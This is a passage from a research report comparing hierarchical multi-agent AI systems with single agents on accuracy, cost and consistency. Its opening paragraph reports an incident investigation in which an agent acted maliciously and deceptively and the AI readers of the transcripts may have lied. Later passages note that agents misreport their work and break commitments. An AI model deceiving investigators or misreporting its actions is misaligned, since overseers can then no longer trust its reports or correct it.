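They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using an estimated $400,000 of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of data. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the summary did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive.

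METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI. The readers were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that some readers lied.

Automated readers can do much better on a narrow question. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. The detector has a list of common discrepancies to look for, such as a test that covered less than the report implied. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

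Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. On 99 claims that their matching rules couldn't settle, the model labeled 66 as supported by the log, while human coders labeled only 36 as supported. The model and the coders agreed on just 55 of the 99 claims. The researchers then chose not to draw conclusions from the model's labels. An orchestrator that used such a model to check its workers would accept many reports that a person would question.

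### What each kind of log reveals

Suppose a single agent had also got the margin wrong, and that the software kept full inputs and outputs for both systems. An observer could learn different things from the two logs:

| Question | Hierarchy | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model see "in thousands" when it divided? | No, the analyst's context contained only the two figures | Yes, if the filing was still in its context |
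| Where did the unit drop out? | Between worker A's input and its report | The log may not show a clear point |
| What was the lookup supposed to return? | The assignment states it | The agent may never have written it down |
| Did a summary lose information? | Possibly at every handoff | Only if software shortened the history |

Each agent in a hierarchy receives only some of the information, so the log can show what an agent could not have learned during the run. The analyst never received the heading, so it can't have overlooked it. A single agent with the filing in its context could have seen the heading, and its log doesn't show whether it ignored the heading or misunderstood it. The hierarchy's log doesn't show this for worker A either, but it narrows the search to one short subtask. This advantage disappears if agents share a full history, as a fork in Claude Code does, or communicate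 through a channel that the log doesn't cover.

A single agent's decisions are easier to follow because one log shows the evidence in the order the agent collected it, and the observer does not have to compare several agents' accounts of the same work. There is also no orchestrator that might repeat a worker's false claim, although the agent can still misreport its own actions to the user.

The comparison also depends on what the software records. A log of only the hierarchy's messages would leave out the filing, but an ordinary log of a single agent's tool calls and results would include it.

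## Are hierarchies more reliable than a single agent?

Delegation can make a run's log easier to search without making the run's answer more likely to be correct. A reliable system must be both accurate and consistent, but nearly every comparison of hierarchies with single agents measures only accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right, usually in one attempt at each. Hierarchies are much more accurate than single agents on some tasks and much less accurate on others, and they usually cost several times as much.

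### One comparison, six kinds of task

The largest controlled comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), first released as a preprint in December 2025. It covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, one of the five arrangements described at the start, and one of six tests. The main models were three versions of GPT-5, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, and three Claude Sonnet models up to 4.5. All the arrangements used the same task prompts and tools.

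In the centralized arrangement, an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models:

| Test | Kind of task | Single agent (%) | Hierarchy (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | −1.2% |
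| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 52.2 | 50.6 | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | 27.8 | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | −50.3% |

Kim and colleagues give overall averages of 46.3% for the hierarchy and 46.6% for the single agent. Those figures match the averages for just the four tests in an earlier version of the study. With SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench included, the averages from the table are about 44% and 45.5%. Neither pair of averages shows the two results that matter most to a developer, the hierarchy's large gain on financial analysis and its large loss on PlanCraft.

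The researchers explain the difference by comparing traces. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and made the wall. The hierarchy assigned one worker to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third worker was needed, and the hierarchy used the rest of the budget on messages.

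On a financial question, one worker studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for another's result, and the orchestrator combined their reports. In the researchers' single-agent example, the agent explored its sources one after another and still had not looked widely enough after seven turns.

The margin case is a financial question, but it is more like the diorite wall. Workers A and B can look up their figures at the same time, which saves a few seconds. The division then needs both figures and the check needs the filing, so a single agent that has opened the filing can finish in a step or two.

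#### Were the budgets equal?

According to Kim and colleagues, all the systems had the same total budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. Other figures in the study are hard to reconcile with this. The hierarchy took 27.7 turns per task and the single agent 7.2, a difference the study reports as 285% coordination overhead. The hierarchy also solved about a third as many tasks per 1,000 tokens as the single agent, although their success rates were almost the same. The study limited the single agent to 10 turns but allowed three workers three turns each in each of five rounds, or 45 in total.

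If the hierarchy really had more computation, that may explain part of its gain on financial analysis. Those questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, so a single agent limited to ten turns may not have had enough turns for some of them. Extra computation can't explain why the hierarchy did worse on PlanCraft despite taking more turns.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a system's success from features of the model, the task and the arrangement. In this formula, the effect of adding agents depends on *P*, the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average:

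effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

The effect is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, the formula predicts that adding agents will make the system worse. The proposed reason is that a strong single agent leaves few failures to fix, while coordination overhead stays the same.

The published abstract reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of using several agents in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. That score appears to compare the single agent with the best of the four multi-agent arrangements. The detailed results also allow a separate count for the hierarchy, over 18 combinations of model and test:

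| Single agent's success | Hierarchy better | Equal | Hierarchy worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 45% or more | 0 | 0 | 9 |

So the rule is better at predicting when a hierarchy won't help than when it will. An orchestrator never helped when a single agent already solved about half the tasks, and it helped only about half the time when the single agent solved fewer. All four cases below 45% in which the hierarchy didn't help came from Terminal-Bench.

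Chance probably exaggerates the pattern. Each of these results comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent that gets lucky on 20 tasks will score above the threshold, and almost any other system will then look worse.

### Which findings survive the statistical checks?

The researchers checked their regression in two ways. The first accounts for configurations on the same test resembling each other, which means the 260 configurations provide much less evidence than 260 independent ones would. The second accounts for testing 19 effects at once, since some will look significant by luck. By convention, a *p*-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

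| Effect | Uncorrected p | Allowing for shared tests | Allowing for 19 effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrangements do better where a single agent does well | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| More agents help less where a single agent does well | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Success is higher on tests with more tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 | below 0.001 |
| The link between efficiency and success changes with the number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
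| The link between error growth and success changes with the single agent's success | 0.022 | 0.030 | Not significant |

Only the first effect passes both checks. It shows that tasks which are easy for one agent tend to be easy for several. Kim and colleagues take it to confirm that strong single agents leave little for a team to add, but that doesn't follow. The threshold depends on the second effect, which passes neither check.

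The threshold is therefore a rough guide that fits the tests in the study. The published version describes it more cautiously than the preprint, as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

Results from three newer models mildly favor hierarchies. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in a hierarchy, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% and 44%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 34% and 48%. The regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held out from the original data, but it wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best for all three newer models.

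### Do hierarchies contain errors?

In a January 2026 blog post about the first version of the study, Kim and colleagues reported that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized systems by a factor of 4.4. They presented the result under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature". A reader could easily conclude that a hierarchy makes about a quarter as many mistakes as a group of independent agents.

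The preprint defines the two figures differently, as trace-level estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the record of a run. A single agent has a value of 1.0, so the hierarchy did worse even on this measure.

The preprint also defines a ratio based on whether the systems finished their tasks:

task-level amplification = (1 − success rate of several agents) / (1 − success rate of one agent)

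Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from their overall success rates, it is 1.01 for the hierarchy and 1.18 for independent agents, a far smaller difference than that between 4.4 and 17.2. The hierarchy's ratio varies greatly by task. On financial analysis it is 0.57, so the hierarchy failed a little more than half as often as the single agent, while on PlanCraft it is 1.66.

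In the regression, the trace-level figure had no significant effect on success by itself (p = 0.66). Its effect in combination with the single agent's success rate passed only one of the two checks.

There is better evidence that an orchestrator catches particular kinds of mistake. Single agents omitted facts they had already established 16% to 25% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with 8% for the hierarchy. Numerical errors, which include unit conversion mistakes, fell only from 21–24% to 18%. The hybrid arrangement, in which workers also message each other, had more numerical errors than the single agent, at 26%. The margin run contains an omission and a unit error, so an orchestrator might have caught them, but these figures give little reason to rely on that.

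This result fits the earlier experiments with deliberately faulty agents, in which hierarchies lost less performance than other multi-agent designs. Both results support choosing a hierarchy over a group of agents with no one checking their work, but neither shows that a hierarchy is safer than a single agent.

### Can a message contain more than its source?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from that context. Because the agents produce *M* from *C* alone, the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives:

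I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing can lose information about the answer but can't create any. It follows that the lowest possible error rate using the context is no higher than the lowest possible error rate using the messages:

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

The proof is that an agent with the context could always write the same messages itself and then do whatever the receiving agent would have done with them, making exactly the same errors. It may also have a better option, such as going back to the original text.

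The margin case shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the amounts in a filing are equally likely to be in thousands or in millions. An agent that has read the heading can get the unit right every time, but one that receives only the message "4,200" has to guess, so its lowest possible error rate on the unit is 50%. Including the unit in the message would remove this difference.

The argument is correct, but it depends on assumptions that often fail in practice:

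- *The workers add no information.* If a worker opens a web page that the single agent never reads, its message can contain facts that are not in *C*. Most of the hierarchies discussed so far use workers for this purpose.
- *The single agent makes the best possible use of its context.* A real model may overlook a heading in a 200-page filing, and a short message from a worker that has found it may then be more useful than the filing itself.

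The inequality also doesn't mention cost. Whether one agent does better for the same amount of reasoning is a question for experiments.

### Tests at equal reasoning budgets

Tran and Kiela tested this on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They limited thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent could use the full limit, while a team had to divide it among its agents.

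The sequential team had a planner, workers that each took one step and passed on the result, and an aggregator. In the parallel version, which is closest to an ordinary hierarchy, the workers answered separate parts of the question at the same time. In the debate, two agents each answered the whole question and criticised each other's answers. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across both question sets and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

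| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

The teams did better with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela consider that too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. With 5,000 or more, it scored about three to four points higher than the two designs that split the question, while the debate nearly caught up. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in a debate than alone at every budget. Splitting a question therefore seems to have done more harm than using several agents.

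The systems did not always use their full token allowances. With 1,000 tokens allowed, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible reasoning on average, yet it did better than the sequential team, which wrote about 500.

The single agent did better overall, but not on every question. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly both alone and in the sequential team, another 124 only when alone, and 72 only in the team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped it find answers that the single agent missed. However, in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team answered correctly.

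#### When the team catches up

According to the theory, a team can outperform a single agent when a model can't make good use of its context. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the context in four ways and compared Qwen3-30B alone with the sequential team on MuSiQue, allowing 1,000 thinking tokens.

| Damage to the context | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacing words or parts of words with a blank symbol | Single agent ahead at 30% damage, team ahead at 70% |
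| Replacing them with random ones | Single agent ahead at 30%, team clearly ahead at 70% |
| Deleting them | Single agent ahead at 30%, about equal at 50%, single agent slightly ahead at the heaviest level |
| Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic | Single agent ahead throughout, by less than with a clean context |

The team did best when the text was badly corrupted, which is rare in ordinary work. Irrelevant but readable text is much more common, for example in a long web search, and the single agent kept its lead with that kind of text. However, the experiment added sentences to short questions, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent has accumulated 200,000 tokens of web pages.

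None of these systems had tools, so the results apply only to the steps after looking up the facts, such as the analyst's division in the margin case. The results agree with the earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that one agent playing several roles in turn often does about as well as separate agents.

### Results in favour of hierarchies

Anthropic's research system is probably the best-known success. Anthropic reported that in an internal evaluation in 2025, a hierarchy with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The hierarchy succeeded by dividing the companies among its workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

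That task suits a hierarchy very well. Workers can search for each company's board independently, and each search produces a lot of text that nobody needs afterwards. The result is a short list of names, so a worker is unlikely to leave anything important out of its report.

Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that Anthropic's agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as a chat. The hierarchy therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Some of its advantage might disappear if the single agent used as many, but one agent can't always do so usefully, because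 its context window fills up, whereas each worker in a hierarchy has its own.

Hierarchies may also allow developers to use smaller models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (ICLR 2026) compared teams of small models, each with an orchestrator and a few specialised workers, with much larger models working alone. On tasks similar to GAIA's, which need many tool calls, the teams consistently did better, even when the large models had similar access to tools. This result can help developers choose between the two kinds of system, but because the systems differ in both model size and design, it does not show the effect of adding an orchestrator to a given model.

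The study also found that the orchestrator's ability mattered more than the workers'. Letting the orchestrator reason before acting brought the largest gains, while letting the workers do so helped little or made results worse. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. But the differences they found were only 2 to 5 percentage points, and the two studies used different models and tasks, so developers can't yet rely on either finding as a rule.

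#### An orchestrator that never splits the task

Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, use workers in another way. Their orchestrator gives every worker the whole problem and has three possible actions:

1. *Discover*: a new worker solves the problem using an approach that the orchestrator suggests.
2. *Compare*: a worker reads several earlier solutions and writes a better one.
3. *Accept*: a verifier tries to refute a proposed answer. If it fails, the run ends. If it succeeds, its own answer joins the others and the run continues.

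The orchestrator leaves the solving to the workers. It keeps the results of all earlier actions in its context, while each worker starts afresh. In the margin case, several workers would each read the filing and calculate the margin. A worker that missed the unit would probably get a different answer from the rest, and that difference would be a reason to check.

Meng and Zhang tested three models on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard set of expert questions, and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They ran everything three times. GSA, an existing method with no orchestrator, collects a fixed number of separate answers and has the model combine them in one step. These are the average scores in per cent:

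| Test and model | One call | Majority vote | GSA | ODSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, Gemma 4 31B | 42.7 | 44.7 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| HLE, GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 50.0 |
| HLE, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0 | 65.3 | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B | 81.3 | | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7 | | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7 | | 98.7 | 99.3 |

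ODSA improved on a single call every time, by 9.0 points on average, but cost 9 to 22 times as much. The researchers set the other two methods to cost about the same as ODSA. ODSA beat GSA by only 1.6 points on average, less than one question out of 50. Most of the gain over a single call therefore seems to come from producing and combining several solutions, and only a little from having an orchestrator decide what to do next.

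Removing parts of the system one at a time didn't show that any one was essential either. Without the verifier, accuracy on HLE fell by 3 to 4 points for two models and rose by 3 for the third. Without the suggested approaches, GPT-OSS scored 7 points higher.

ODSA was good at recognising a correct answer among its candidates. When at least one of its candidate solutions on HLE was correct, it returned a correct answer 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for GSA. The margin case would require this ability if only one of three workers noticed the unit.

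### Cognition and Anthropic change their advice

In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In a later session, which the host wrote up as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), Yan compared a divided task to a game of telephone. One example was a copy of the game Flappy Bird. If one worker makes the background and another makes the bird, each has to choose a style, and the styles may not match even if both workers follow their instructions.

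*Cognition / Devin* summarises Yan's remedy as sharing an agent's full trace with the others, not just a message about the subtask. This gives a worker the decisions behind its assignment, but it also fills every worker's context, which removes one of the main reasons for having workers.

Experiments on programming agents that work as equals support Yan's concern. In *CooperBench* (2026), adding a second agent tended to make the result worse. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke their commitments, and misunderstood what the other agent was doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. An orchestrator could prevent some of these problems by deciding who does what, but a worker can break a commitment to an orchestrator too.

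Cognition partly changed its position ten months later. Cognition (2026) announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. The blog gu-log summarises the new rule: only one agent at a time should make changes, while others contribute ideas and criticism. It lists three uses:

- A reviewer with a fresh context checks finished code. It finds two bugs per proposed change on average, about 58% of them severe.
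- An agent can ask a different leading model for advice.
- A managing agent divides a large job among others and combines their results.

The first two avoid the Flappy Bird problem because the extra agents don't write any part of the product. The third is a true hierarchy, so Cognition no longer rejects the design altogether.

Anthropic promoted its multi-agent research system in 2025, but in October 2026 its *Building agents* (2026) advised companies to merge many of their workers into the main agent. These were mostly routers, which pass each request to a specialist, as well as planners and specialists for one product or department. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent that loaded extra instructions when needed frequently gave better results than a team of workers, often faster and at lower cost. Anthropic gives no scores for these comparisons.

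One company had a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer service agent. The specialists made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and passing requests between them slowed the replies. Anthropic believes that companies often create such designs by giving each department its own agent.

It still recommends workers, and uses them in its own products, in these situations:

| Situation | Why a worker may help |
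|---|---|
| The main context has grown so long that results measurably suffer | The worker keeps the bulky material in its own context |
| Several tasks can run at once | Each worker has a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards |
| One agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions | Each worker has fewer tools and one set of instructions |
| Someone has to check finished work | The verifier needs the result and the criteria, not the whole history |
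| Different parts of the job need different permissions | Software can limit each worker separately |

In its earlier guide, Anthropic also recommends dividing work by the context each part needs, not by type of activity. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasons for its choices. In one experiment with separate planning, programming, testing and reviewing agents, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The margin system also wrongly divides work by activity, since it assigns finding a figure and using it to different agents, although both tasks need the filing.

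The guide recommends verifiers but warns that they often approve work after it passes only one or two tests, so developers should tell a verifier exactly what to check. Anthropic also distinguishes searching for bugs, where one agent's failure does not affect another's work, from building a large program, where agents depend on each other and are much harder to coordinate.

Cognition and Anthropic started from opposite positions but now mostly agree. Both prefer a single agent for work whose parts affect each other, and both use additional agents to search, review and handle separable jobs. Their advice fits the gain on financial analysis and the loss on PlanCraft, but neither company has published a controlled test of it.

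### What the extra agents cost

The studies count costs in different units, so only rough comparisons are possible:

| System | Compared with | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized arrangement (Kim and colleagues) | A single agent | 3.8 times as many turns | About −1.5 points on average; +28 on financial analysis |
| Anthropic's research system | A single agent | Nearly 4 times as many tokens | 90.2% on an internal evaluation |
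| Multi-agent systems in Anthropic's tests | A single agent on equivalent tasks | 3 to 10 times as many tokens | Varies |
| ODSA (Meng and Zhang) | One call to the model | 9 to 22 times the price | +9.0 points on average |

Dividing the cost per question by the success rate gives the cost per correct answer. If cost rises in line with the number of turns, the hierarchy on financial analysis costs 3.8 times as much per question but gets 1.8 times as many right, so each correct answer costs about 2.1 times as much. On SWE-bench Verified, where the success rate hardly changes, each correct answer costs about four times as much.

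Paying twice as much may be sensible if a wrong answer is expensive. But the fair comparison is with a single agent given the same budget, which it could spend on a second attempt or on checking its own work. Anthropic also warns that several agents often take longer in total than one, despite working in parallel, because they do much more computation. It considers thoroughness, not speed, the main reason to use them.

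### Average accuracy and consistency

None of these results shows how consistently a system performs when it repeats the same task. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of 100 margin questions correctly. The first always gets the same 80 right. The second has an 80% chance on every question. If qᵢ is the chance of success on question *i*, the two measures over *k* attempts are:

average accuracy = mean of qᵢ
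share of questions answered correctly every time = mean of qᵢᵏ

The first system answers 80% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, while the second does so for only 0.8⁵, or 33%. A company could use the first system safely once it knew which questions to avoid, but it could never fully trust the second.

A hierarchy could make results more or less consistent from run to run. Each handoff adds a point where runs can diverge, such as when a worker includes the unit in one run and omits it in the next. But when several workers answer the same question, they can outvote or correct one that gets it wrong.

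Among these comparisons, only Meng and Zhang report how much each method's overall score varied over repeated runs. On HLE, the standard deviation over three runs was 2.3 points for ODSA and 4.2 for a single call with Gemma, 3.5 and 3.1 with GPT-OSS, and 2.3 and 4.0 with DeepSeek. ODSA's scores varied less with two of the three models, but three runs are too few to measure variation well, and each question is worth two points.

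A system can also get the same total score in every run while its answers to individual questions vary. It might get 30 of 50 questions right every time, but a different 30 each time. Kim and colleagues' margins of error don't measure this variation either, because they come from resampling the tasks in the results, not from running the same tasks again.

No published study appears to have compared how consistently a hierarchy and a single agent succeed on repeated runs of the same task at equal cost. A developer could do this with a simple experiment that runs 50 questions ten times with each design, on the same budget, and counts the questions each answers correctly in all ten runs.
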